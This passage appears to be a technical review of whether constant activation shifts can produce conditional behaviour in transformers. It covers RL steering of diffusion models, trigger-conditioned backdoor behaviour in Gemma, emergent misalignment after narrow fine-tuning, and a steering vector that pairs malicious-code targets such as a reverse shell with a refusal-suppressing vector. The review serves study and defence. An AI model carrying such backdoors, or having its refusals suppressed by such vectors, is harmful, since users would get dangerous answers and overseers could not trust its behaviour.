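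What bias training can achieve still depends on the frozen weights. When Williams and colleagues drew the recurrent weights from too narrow a distribution, bias training failed to produce the oscillation they wanted, while training all the weights of a network with the same number of trainable parameters succeeded. Their networks also have a separate trainable bias for each hidden unit, which a shift to the residual stream does not provide. In the largest GPT-3 model, the shift has 12,288 numbers and the next MLP has 49,152 units, so the shift cannot set every unit's threshold independently.

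### A trigger and an unconditional vector

The best example in a language model comes from Wang and colleagues, whose adapters added vectors to Gemma 3 12B that lay close to a single line. They measured this using absolute values of cosines, so the vectors could still differ in length or point in opposite directions. To test whether a gate was needed, they trained a plain steering vector in place of the adapter.

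In one task, researchers trained a model on examples that consistently chose the riskier of two options, or consistently the safer one, without labelling the options as risky or safe. They then tested whether the model could identify its own attitude to risk. A vector at layer 22 did at least as well as a LoRA adapter on this test. In the model's vocabulary, the words closest to the average output of an adapter trained on the safer choices included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in other languages. The researchers suggest that the base model already represents the concept, that other parts of the model already use this representation, and that training only has to push activations towards it.

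That behaviour is unconditional, so it is no surprise that a constant is enough. In a harder version, the model had to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. Wang and colleagues added the vector at the last token before the answer on every prompt, with or without the trigger. Accuracy was still about 100% on new examples of the same kind.

Wang and colleagues added the vector to the MLP's output before a normalisation step, which rescales the sum of the two. The change to the residual stream was therefore not quite constant, because it depended somewhat on the MLP's output. They do not measure how much this contributed, and their own explanation is about attention.

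The proposed explanation is that the shift changes the query at the last token in later layers. If the new query matches the keys of the trigger tokens, and the values of those tokens happen to point towards risky answers, then the model retrieves "risky" whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Suppose a head gives the trigger token 10% of its attention, and the shift raises that token's score by ln 9 (about 2.2) without changing any other score. The odds of attending to the trigger go from 1:9 to 1:1, so its share rises to 50%. If its value contributes 1 along the risky direction and the other values contribute nothing, the head's output in that direction rises from 0.1 to 0.5. In a prompt with no trigger, the scores stay the same relative to each other, so the output in that direction stays at 0.

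Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, work out the general rule. Adding a fixed vector r to a query changes the score of token j relative to token j′ by

r·(kⱼ − kⱼ′)/√d,

where the k's are the keys of tokens in the text and d is the width of the head. Luo and colleagues also removed from their steering vectors the directions along which keys vary most. Removing directions that covered only 20% of the variance was enough to eliminate most of the steering effect, and the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks recovered.

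A shift that directs an attention head to a trigger can also direct it away from something else the model needs. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically received 80% of a head's attention, and steering often moved attention away from those tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested the query part of their explanation. They ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries with the base model's, from a starting layer through the last layer, and varied the starting layer. When they replaced the queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working, so the changed queries seem to be necessary. The experiment does not establish that the extra attention goes to the trigger tokens, or that those tokens' values point towards risk, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

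There is also a limit on how far the result generalises. The out-of-distribution test asked whether the model could report that it had a backdoor, and both the vector and LoRA scored below the unmodified model. So the vector learned a conditional behaviour on prompts like those in training, and there is no evidence that it learned anything broader. Because LoRA failed as well, the failure doesn't count against constant shifts in particular. (Vectors trained to misbehave only in one narrow domain are a separate case, which the next section covers.)

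### Reinforcement learning in image and video generators

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* that rendering the phrase a user asks for mostly does not need a different change for every prompt. A diffusion transformer makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. At each step it predicts a velocity, the direction in which the image should change. Developers often fine-tune such models with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards images that score well on measures such as text legibility or predicted human preference.

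For each of eight public models fine-tuned in this way, Meral and colleagues froze the base model and added constant vectors to the outputs of its blocks. They trained the vectors to reproduce the fine-tuned model's velocities, without using the reward. The vectors were the same for every prompt, every token within a stream and every random seed. Their recovery share is the fraction of the fine-tuned model's gain in reward that the vectors reproduced. As a baseline, they also tried using the average difference between the block outputs of the fine-tuned and base models as the vectors.

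| Base model | What the reward measured | Recovery, averaged vectors | Recovery, fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M (images) | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore, no penalty for drifting from the base model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Text rendering | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Composition of several objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev (images) | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
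| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | Human preference (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B (video) | Rule-checked visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

In the text-rendering task, the base model wrote the requested text exactly right 21.4% of the time, the RL-tuned model 62.9% and the steered base model 60.2%. The vectors contain no information about which words a prompt requests, so that information must come from the frozen model. The share above 100% is possible because the vectors imitate velocities, and an imperfect imitation can score higher or lower than the original.

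The constant shift for SD3.5-M consists of 188 vectors, one for each combination of 47 block outputs, two halves of the denoising schedule and two passes through the model (with the prompt and with an empty prompt). Together they contain 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the RL-trained LoRA adapter. The experiment therefore tests whether the gates are needed, but doesn't show how much a single direction can do.

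The evidence on that question is fairly strong. Meral and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter with as many parameters as the vectors, on the same data, so the two differed mainly in whether they had input-dependent gates. They found no detectable difference on the five image models they checked or on the visual puzzles. On text rendering, for instance, the adapter recovered 97.0% and the vectors 94.4%, a difference within the margin of error. On Wan2.1 the adapter did worse, at 69.7%. A much larger adapter, of rank 32, came closer than the vectors to the RL-tuned model on PickScore, gaining 1.57 points compared with 1.47 for the vectors and 1.61 for the RL-tuned model.

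The vectors' shortfall seems to come from the imitation rather than the lack of gates. When Meral and colleagues ran RL on the vectors alone, starting from zero, they achieved 104.6% of the original gain on text rendering and 103.6% on PickScore with SD3.5-M. Constant vectors did less well in another experiment, where fine-tuning had taught the model an unfamiliar subject.

A steered model can recover most of the reward without computing the same thing as the RL-tuned one. For text rendering, the vectors recovered 94.4% of the reward but closed only 68.9% of the gap between the velocities of the base and RL-tuned models (measured as mean squared error). RL seems to make weight changes that a constant can imitate unusually well. When the researchers replaced part of the RL-trained adapter with random numbers, vectors fitted to the result removed 32.6% of the mismatch, compared with 68.8% for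 the real adapter.

### Fitted and averaged vectors

The last two columns of the table show that the method used to find a constant shift matters. Averaging finds the constant that best matches the fine-tuned model's activations at each layer, while fitting finds the constants that best match its final output. For text rendering, the averaged vectors recovered 21.5% of the gain and the fitted ones 94.4%.

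On PickScore, the averaged vectors pointed in roughly the right direction but gained less than the fitted vectors, mostly because they were too short. Lengthening them raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. On text rendering, the averaged vectors pointed in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the component along the averaged vectors from the fitted ones, the remainder kept 96% of the gain. More than one direction can work, since two fits from different starting points achieved nearly the same gain with vectors whose cosine similarity was only 0.33.

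So a constant shift can be wrong at the layer where it is added and still produce the right behaviour from the network. The 89% that Gröger and colleagues measured for the constant part of LoRA's additions therefore describes activations, not the fraction of the behaviour that a constant could produce. Based on the text-rendering evidence, that fraction may be much higher than the average activation change would suggest.

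The position of the vectors in the network also matters. In SD3.5-M, which has 24 blocks, keeping only the vectors in the first eight blocks preserved about half of the text-rendering gain, and keeping only those in the last eight preserved about 15%. This would be expected if the frozen layers after a shift make its effect depend on the prompt, because a late shift passes through few of them.

### How attention makes one shift specific to a prompt

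SD3.5-M keeps text tokens and image tokens in two separate streams, and in its joint attention every token can attend to both. Meral and colleagues derive what happens in one head when every text key moves by the same vector δ_key and every text value by the same vector δ_val. Let m be the share of an image token's attention that goes to text, q its query and d the width of the head. The new share m′ satisfies

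m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ_key/√d).

The shift multiplies the odds of attending to text by a factor that depends on the query. The head's output then moves by

(m′ − m)(t − g) + m′ δ_val,

where t is the attention-weighted average of the original text values and g is the same average for the image values.

In this example, three image tokens each start with half of their attention on text, and t = (1, 0), g = (0, 1) and δ_val = (0, 0.4).

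| q·δ_key/√d | Odds multiplied by | Share on text, before and after | Movement of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (ln 3) | 3 | 0.5 → 0.75 | (0.25, 0.05) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | (0, 0.2) |
| −1.10 | 1/3 | 0.5 → 0.25 | (−0.25, 0.35) |

The same two constants move the three outputs in three different directions. A different prompt would change t, which would also change these directions. If t were (0, 2), the extra attention in the top row would contribute (0, 0.25) instead of (0.25, −0.25). A vector that contains no information about the prompt can therefore make a model's drawings match the prompt more closely.

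The formula is an idealisation. SD3.5-M normalises activations before attention, so a constant added to the text stream does not shift every key identically. For that case, Meral and colleagues derive an approximation for small changes, in which every term can still depend on the prompt.

They also tested directly whether the effect passes through the text keys and values. In the steered model, they made image tokens read the base model's text keys and values and changed nothing else. Only 20.5% of the text-rendering gain and 10.5% of the PickScore gain remained. The same replacement in the RL-tuned models left 26.4% and 24.5%. When they gave the RL-tuned text-rendering model the keys and values of the *steered* base model, it kept 95.2% of its gain, but only 44.0% if the steering vectors came from the PickScore model. RL and the constant vectors thus seem to act by much the same route, at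 least in this model.

### When a key shift cancels

The key shift works in joint attention because it applies only to text tokens, not image tokens. In cross-attention, image tokens attend only to text tokens, so a shift shared by all the text keys cancels in the softmax, as a key bias does in a language model. A shared value shift still works, but it adds the same vector to every image token's output.

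Meral and colleagues could check this prediction in Wan2.1 because it uses cross-attention. Adding a constant to everything the cross-attention reads from the text recovered 95% of the gain from RL, while adding one only to the input of the keys recovered 1%. The cancellation is not quite exact, because Wan2.1 normalises its keys. On another set of prompts, the figures were 108% and −8%, and the −8% was indistinguishable from zero.

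The same reasoning applies to a language model with a constant shift at every position. If we ignore normalisation and position encodings, the shift moves every query in the next attention layer by the same Δq and every key by the same Δk. Of the three terms in the earlier formula for how an attention score changes, only Δq·k differs between attended tokens, so the other two cancel in the softmax. The remaining term depends on the attended token but not on the attending one. A constant shift can therefore make a head favour tokens of a certain kind from every position, as in the explanation Wang and colleagues propose. It cannot directly give the next layer a new rule for matching pairs of tokens, such as "attend to words in the same language as the current one". Low-rank changes to the query and key matrices can do this, because the Δq and Δk they produce vary with the input.

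If the shift applies only at some tokens, the term q·Δk no longer cancels. This is like joint attention, with the shifted tokens in the role of the text.

### The limits of prefix-tuning

Prefix-tuning is a related method that trains a few artificial tokens and places them before the real ones in each attention layer. The prefix is the same for every input, much like a constant shift. Meral and colleagues note that Petrov, Torr and Bibi had derived a formula for it analogous to their own. With a single prefix token whose value is v, a head's output o becomes

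(1 − α)o + αv,

where α is the share of attention that the prefix takes. The prefix pulls the output towards a fixed vector, and the input affects only how hard it pulls.

The prefix also leaves the proportions among the real tokens unchanged. If a head gave two tokens 60% and 40% of its attention and the prefix takes half, they get 30% and 20%. So if a head attends mostly to the smallest number in a list, no prefix at that layer can make it attend mostly to the largest. Similarly, adding the same shift to the keys of all text tokens changes the balance between text and image but not the proportions within either group.

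*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) questions the common view that prefix-tuning cannot alter attention patterns. It reports large changes in experiments, and these grew with prefix length. But it also derives the same kind of formula, in which a prefix reweights the original output and adds vectors by an amount that depends on the query. The two positions are compatible because a long prefix takes a lot of attention away from the real tokens and can change the patterns in later layers, while the proportions among the real tokens at the same layer stay the same.

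The earlier limit still holds despite a later theorem that seems to challenge it more seriously. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. They also show that prefixes can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function in a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to sequence length. These results are compatible with the earlier limit because they let the prefix grow with the required precision. Each prefix token adds its own value vector and its own share of attention, so a long prefix amounts to many directions with many nonlinear gates. The theorem also shows only that some pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator, and a particular language model may not have suitable weights. The theorem of Williams and colleagues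 on biases is similar in both respects.

### What a constant shift cannot supply

On input x, the edited layer produces activations h(x), and the rest of the frozen network turns them into the output f(h(x)). A constant shift b changes this output to f(h(x) + b). If f is linear over the range of activations involved, the output changes by the same amount for every input. For the shift to have a conditional effect, f must contain a nonlinearity that treats target and off-target inputs differently.

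In the simplest example, ReLU(c + s − 3), the shift works because c already feeds into the unit. If the weight on c were zero, the unit would compute ReLU(s − 3), and no value of s would make it depend on c. The unit must also be connected to the behaviour, or switching it on would have no effect on the behaviour. The sign of the weight on c matters too, because ReLU(c + s − 3) never decreases as c grows. If a larger output promotes the behaviour, no shift can make this unit promote it only when the trigger is *absent*. That would require another unit whose output falls as c grows.

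Attention has the same requirements. Directing a head to a trigger token is useless if that token's value has no effect on the answer. In the joint attention formula, if the average text value t equals the average image value g, moving attention between the two streams does not change the output.

It is hard to know in advance whether a network meets these requirements, and a base model's failures are a poor guide. Meral and colleagues selected composition prompts that the base model had failed with three random seeds. With a fourth seed, it succeeded on only 14.9% of them. The RL-tuned model's success rate was 64 percentage points higher, and the constant vectors recovered 97.7% of that improvement. The base model could evidently already perform most of the computations these prompts required, but it seldom used them successfully. Meral and colleagues hypothesise that RL mainly steers a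 model towards what it can already compute. They leave open whether new input-dependent computations that current RL methods fail to learn could improve performance on these rewards.

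## Does training find a conditional solution when one exists?

Training often misses a conditional solution that the model could express, because the training data doesn't require one. The loss measures only how well the model does on its training examples, and two settings of the same weight change can fit those examples about equally well but behave very differently on other inputs.

The trigger experiment by Wang and colleagues was an easy case for finding a conditional solution because their data included prompts without the trigger. A vector that always made the model choose the risky option would have got those prompts wrong. Fine-tuning data often cover only the target inputs, and training then does not penalize an unconditional change, whatever its effect on other inputs.

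Emergent misalignment is the best-studied example. Fine-tuning a model on bad data from one narrow area, such as wrong medical advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas too, for instance by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

Most studies measure emergent misalignment by asking the model a few open-ended questions and having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that misalignment rates are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Results can also depend on surface features of the training data, such as answer length. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage*, a few dozen examples of good financial advice seemed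 to fix a misaligned model permanently, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, further training on bad advice made the model misaligned again.

### General and narrow misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned in general. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of new medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't prevent the broad misalignment, even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. At a dilution of 1 to 12, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

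What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. The researchers minimised

L(medical) + λ · KL(other subjects).

Here L is the usual loss on the bad medical advice, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when they are identical. To get text for the penalty, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each medical question, with its good and bad answers, as a parallel example about another subject, such as finance. The two sets of examples differed mainly in subject.

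Researchers trained three kinds of change at layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a steering vector, a rank-one LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. They trained a general version of each without the penalty and a narrow version with it. The penalty worked for all three. The narrow models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

A narrow steering vector exists, so one direction can produce the conditional behaviour. The vector has no gate, so later layers must supply the condition "if the question is medical", as in the previous section. Training without the penalty still ends up at the general vector, so the obstacle is which solution training favours.

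The penalty had to be strong because, with a weaker one, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained parameters. The general direction was still present in those models, but too weak to affect their answers. Soligo and colleagues therefore based their comparison on models whose misalignment stayed narrow under the same scaling.

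They compared the general and narrow solutions in four ways:

- **Loss at a given size.** They rescaled each trained change to a range of norms (overall lengths) and measured the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to do their best, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.
- **Robustness.** They replaced the trained parameters x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 80% of x. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.
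- **Further training.** They removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training on the medical data. The steering vector and the LoRA adapters all reverted to general misalignment.
- **Effect on ordinary text.** For a given norm, the general solution changed the model's predictions on pre-training data more than the narrow one did.

The first three results held for the steering vector and for both ranks of LoRA. A rank-32 adapter has 32 gates that could distinguish medical questions from others, but training still produced the general solution.

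### Why the model reverts

A small example shows why the difference in norm cannot explain everything. Suppose a steering vector (u, w) has two components, where u makes the model misbehave everywhere and w affects only medical answers. Let the training loss be (3u + w − 3)², so a unit of u contributes three times as much to the medical task as a unit of w. The general solution (1, 0) and the narrow solution (0, 3) both bring the loss to zero, but the narrow one is three times as long. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves three times as fast along u as along w and stops at (0.9, 0.3), which is mostly the general component. With a penalty on u², it ends at (0, 3) instead.

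If we now remove the penalty, gradient descent stays at (0, 3), because the loss there is already zero. If the general solution reaches the same loss with a shorter vector, that can explain why training finds it first, but not why a model would leave a narrow solution it already has. To explain that, the general solution must also have a lower loss, or something else, such as weight decay, must favour shorter vectors.

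The general solution, trained without the penalty, should have a somewhat lower loss on the medical data, because a penalty restricts the settings that training can choose from and so can never reduce the lowest loss an adapter can reach. It is less obvious why the penalty should raise the loss here, since it applies to other subjects and a perfect condition would leave the medical answers exactly as they are in the general solution.

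One of the researchers has suggested that the condition is imperfect and that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, penalizes its mistakes heavily. The loss on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer in the training data, so the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose the general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.80 on every medical question. The narrow model gives it 0.85 on the 95% of these questions it treats as medical, but only 0.01 on the 5% it misses.

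| Model | Probability when recognised | Probability when missed | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Narrow | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

The narrow model has a slightly better average probability but a much worse loss. The 5% of cases it misses account for 0.23 of its 0.38 loss.

A condition can increase the loss even if the model never misses a medical question outright. Language models are good at recognising medical questions, and a condition could err on the side of "yes", but the model may still be unsure about some questions. A question about jaw pain, for example, might be medical or dental. If the model is 95% sure that a question falls in the area where it should give bad advice, it might mix its two ways of answering in that proportion. The bad answer then gets a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.76,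 and the loss is 0.27 instead of 0.22. A model that gives bad advice on everything avoids this increase.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. It fits the higher loss of the narrow solutions, but so would any other explanation in which narrowness raises the loss. It also predicts that a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice on questions that are less clearly medical, and that a small share of the training examples should account for most of the difference in loss. The researchers had not tested either prediction when they proposed the explanation in 2025. Soligo and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures of efficiency and stability lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they have not checked whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise. The explanation also leaves open why bad medical advice and, say, contempt for humanity share a direction.

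### Steering vectors from one example

Very little data can be enough for training to find a vector that makes a model broadly misaligned. One researcher optimised steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each on a single example whose target output was malicious code. One target was a reverse shell, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Adding these vectors made the model much more likely to give harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. For example, it sometimes wrote "Resistance is futile" when asked for three thoughts on humans and AI.

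The researcher also had to add a second vector that suppressed refusals, but that vector alone caused much less misalignment. Code that was less blatantly malicious did not seem to have the same effect.

A single example contains no off-target inputs, so it gives the optimiser no information about where the behaviour should stop. A constant shift also has no gate, so it can't memorise the particular prompt. The vector changed the model's general behaviour but barely taught it to produce the target code, which still had a probability of well under one in a million with the vector added. The optimisation method may have contributed, since it aimed for a set probability instead of the highest possible one, but the researcher had not tested how much that mattered.

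Scaling a vector changed how general the misbehaviour was. At low strength, the reverse-shell vector mostly produced words associated with general misalignment, such as talk of domination. At high strength, words about cybersecurity became more common. Scaling up the weakly penalised medical models had the opposite effect and brought out general misalignment. So a vector's effect at one strength doesn't reliably show how narrow it will be at another.

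Adapters, which have gates, did become narrow without any penalty when Soligo and colleagues trained them repeatedly on a handful of examples, about four for a rank-one LoRA and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 LoRA. The gates presumably let the adapters fit features specific to those few prompts. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often than the penalised ones, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. With five examples, the rank-one adapter sometimes became broadly misaligned.

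### Adding off-target inputs to the training data

If the problem is that the training data lacks off-target inputs, adding some should help. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that a small amount of well-chosen data can be enough. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice and compared several ways to keep the misalignment narrow.

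| Training | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| With a KL penalty on the same medical data | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| With 5% random benign data | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| With 5% selected benign data | 1.48% | 52.35% |

Kaczér and colleagues selected ordinary questions and answers on which misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model. None of these misaligned models had trained on the medical data. Adding such examples to the training set raises the training loss of the general solution. The researchers left out refusals, which had made the models' answers less coherent. With about 270 selected examples added to 5,400 medical ones, the model learned to give bad medical advice as often as before and lost nearly all of its general misalignment. The same method worked on bad legal advice, bad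 security advice and insecure code, though each figure comes from a single training run.

They computed their KL penalty on the bad medical advice itself, so it discouraged the narrow behaviour along with everything else. It therefore did worse than the penalty Soligo and colleagues used, which was computed only on other subjects.

It is harder to explain why mixing in benign data worked so much better for Kaczér and colleagues. Soligo and colleagues needed far more benign data and lost most of the narrow behaviour in the process. The approach also failed in *Selective Generalization*, where the model overfitted to a limited set of alignment data, and weighting that data heavily enough to prevent misalignment hurt performance on the task. The kind of benign data probably matters. Soligo and colleagues used good advice on other subjects, while Kaczér and colleagues used a broad collection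 of instructions. The two studies also used different models and evaluations. Kaczér and colleagues tested only rank-32 adapters, so their result doesn't show that benign data would lead training to a narrow solution when the weight change is limited to a single direction.

Even when a model learns a condition from mixed data, that condition may be broader than the one in the data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. The model then gave misaligned answers to some questions that merely mentioned fishing or the sea, but not to the ordinary versions of those questions.

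Changing the optimiser's settings without changing the data has been less successful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell in most of their LoRA runs. They then looked for exceptions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. No run combined a similar or lower loss with meaningfully better alignment, as some might have if a narrow solution with an equally low loss were easy to reach. The search covered only one model and one dataset, and the schedules may all have led to the same region of solutions.

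### Rank and insecure code

Rank made little difference to which solution training reached in the medical experiments, but it seems to matter a great deal in a case Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, using either rank-32 LoRA on all the linear layers or full fine-tuning, and then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. Across four training runs with each method, the instruction-tuned model gave broadly misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. LoRA on secure code produced almost no misalignment, so the effect depended on the flaws in the code.

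A model trained on code may answer any question with code, which would hide its misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt therefore also measured misalignment among coherent prose answers alone. They also repeated the LoRA training at four ranks.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
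| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Broad misalignment falls steadily as the rank rises. The rise in insecure code is much less clear, since the rates at ranks 1 and 32 are the same. Each row comes from one training run, and the difference between the 5.1% at rank 32 and the 3.4% across the repeated runs roughly shows how much individual runs vary.

If the rank-one adapter covered the same matrices as the rank-32 adapter, it had hundreds of read-write pairs, like the adapter that Ward and colleagues trained.

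Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a dedicated circuit for writing insecure code, so it reuses a direction the model already has. They call this the persona direction and estimate it as the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. With more capacity, training can build the dedicated circuit and no longer needs the persona direction.

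Several measurements fit this explanation. The cosine between the persona direction and the average change in activations fell from 0.17 at rank one to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 after full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning on *secure* code also gave a negative cosine, so the negative sign has little to do with insecure code in particular. Full fine-tuning also did not pass through a broadly misaligned stage. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.75% or less at every checkpoint, while the rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% to 13.9% and then settled at around 11%.

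In the original model, a small push along the persona direction reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004. This supports the idea that the direction is a shortcut that a dedicated circuit makes redundant. But the slope for secure code in the original model was −0.37, so most of the shortcut's benefit seems to come from something other than the security flaws.

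Drake and Eberstadt tested this more directly by removing the shortcut. They trained a rank-32 adapter while deleting the persona direction from the activations, then tested the model without the deletion. Of its coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction during training instead. It still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. In this single run, a rank-32 adapter could express a narrower solution than the one training usually finds. They did not report the same test at rank one, so broad misalignment at that rank could still reflect a limit on what the adapter can express.

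### Medical advice under full fine-tuning

More capacity does not help when the training data are bad medical advice. Full fine-tuning on such advice made Qwen2.5-32B give misaligned answers about 22% of the time, even though it had enough capacity for a narrow solution. Drake and Eberstadt did not measure LoRA on this dataset, but results from Soligo and colleagues and from Kaczér and colleagues on similar data suggest that LoRA would also cause broad misalignment.

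To explain the difference, Drake and Eberstadt propose that capacity matters only when the task is far from general misalignment in the model's representations. They suggest that bad medical advice is so close that fitting it directly makes the model broadly misaligned, while insecure code is far away. They could not measure this distance well, so they used the slope of the loss along the persona direction instead.

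| Training data (full fine-tuning) | Rated harmfulness of the text | Size of the loss slope after training | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Ranking the four datasets by slope gives the right order, while ranking them by how openly harmful their text is does not. But four datasets have only 24 possible orders, so a match by chance is not very unlikely, and each dataset had only one run. The slopes also come from models that had already finished training, so they may describe how misaligned a model has become without explaining why.

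In a 7B model, Drake and Eberstadt added a constant vector that steered activations away from the persona during full fine-tuning on medical advice, then removed it before testing. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs, while steering along random directions left the rate at or below its usual level. The model probably learned an opposite shift to compensate for the vector, and that shift remained after the vector was removed. The reverse intervention supports this explanation. When Kaczér and colleagues steered towards an "evil" vector while training on medical advice, general misalignment fell to 0.17%, although bad medical advice also fell, to 29.67%. So the direction that training adds to a model depends on what is already in its activations, and a constant shift can alter the outcome even if it is present only during training.

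It is unclear how far Drake and Eberstadt's account applies beyond Qwen2.5-32B. In 7B and 14B models from the same family, broad misalignment after training on insecure code stayed at around 2% or below at every rank, with no peak at rank one. Gemma-2-27B wrote about twice as much insecure code as its control after training but was only marginally more misaligned, at 1.7% compared with 0.5%. GPT-4o is a more serious problem for the account, because other researchers found that full fine-tuning on insecure code does make it broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o, but they cannot measure the distance in that model. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of emergent misalignment as contested, with rival explanations based on an existing persona, the intent implied by the data, or the training process. Because each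 explanation is based on a different mix of models, datasets and training methods, researchers have not yet been able to test them directly against each other.

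## Which changes need several directions, and how can one tell?

Fine-tuning can change a model's weights in several directions even when one would be enough. Linear algebra gives the minimum rank for a chosen set of displacements, such as two for the three-cycle. But developers usually choose a behaviour, and many sets of displacements might produce it. To show that a behaviour needs several directions, one would have to rule out every single-direction change, and experiments can only try some of them.

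If a constant shift fails to produce the behaviour, the behaviour may need a second write direction, or it may only need a gate that varies the size of the shift along one direction.

### Toy classifiers

Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024), in *Steering Clear*, steered small networks that label an input with several attributes at once. Steering vectors did worse as the researchers packed features more densely into the activations, steered more attributes, or allowed more values per attribute. More expressive adapters, which involve projections, did worse under these conditions only when data were scarce. With little data, steering vectors usually did better than these adapters at every level of complexity. A related 2024 paper, *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering*, gives an example in which adding a fixed vector is not enough and proposes LoReSt,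 which adds a vector that depends linearly on the activation. LoReSt did better than a fixed vector when steering required a more complex transformation, but it needed more data on easy tasks.

A small example suggests why crowding matters. Suppose a network stores red as (1, 0, 0), blue as (0, 1, 0) and green as (0, 0, 1), and reports the colour whose number is largest. Turning every colour into exactly (1, 0, 0) takes displacements of (0, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), which have rank two. But adding (2, 0, 0) to every colour's vector also makes the network always report red, so a constant shift is enough to change the reported colour.

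Suppose the features overlap, so that this push also raises the network's score for "square" by 1. A red circle whose "circle" score was 0.8 above its "square" score now gets the label "square", although its colour needed no change. A gate that is zero on red inputs would prevent this error. Blue circles still need the push, so it must not raise their "square" score, and in a crowded space there may be no such push.

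Neither paper tested language models, and both used only categorical features.

### A missing gate

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a task that needs opposite shifts within one answer. The model receives a document and must return a negative rewrite, a positive rewrite and an exact copy, each in its own field of a structured output. The researchers took one sentiment direction per block from a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations. None of the 40 fixed strengths they tried worked well for both rewrites. When they instead trained a linear gate in each block to set the strength at every token, all four models did well on both rewrites, and the copies were nearly perfect.

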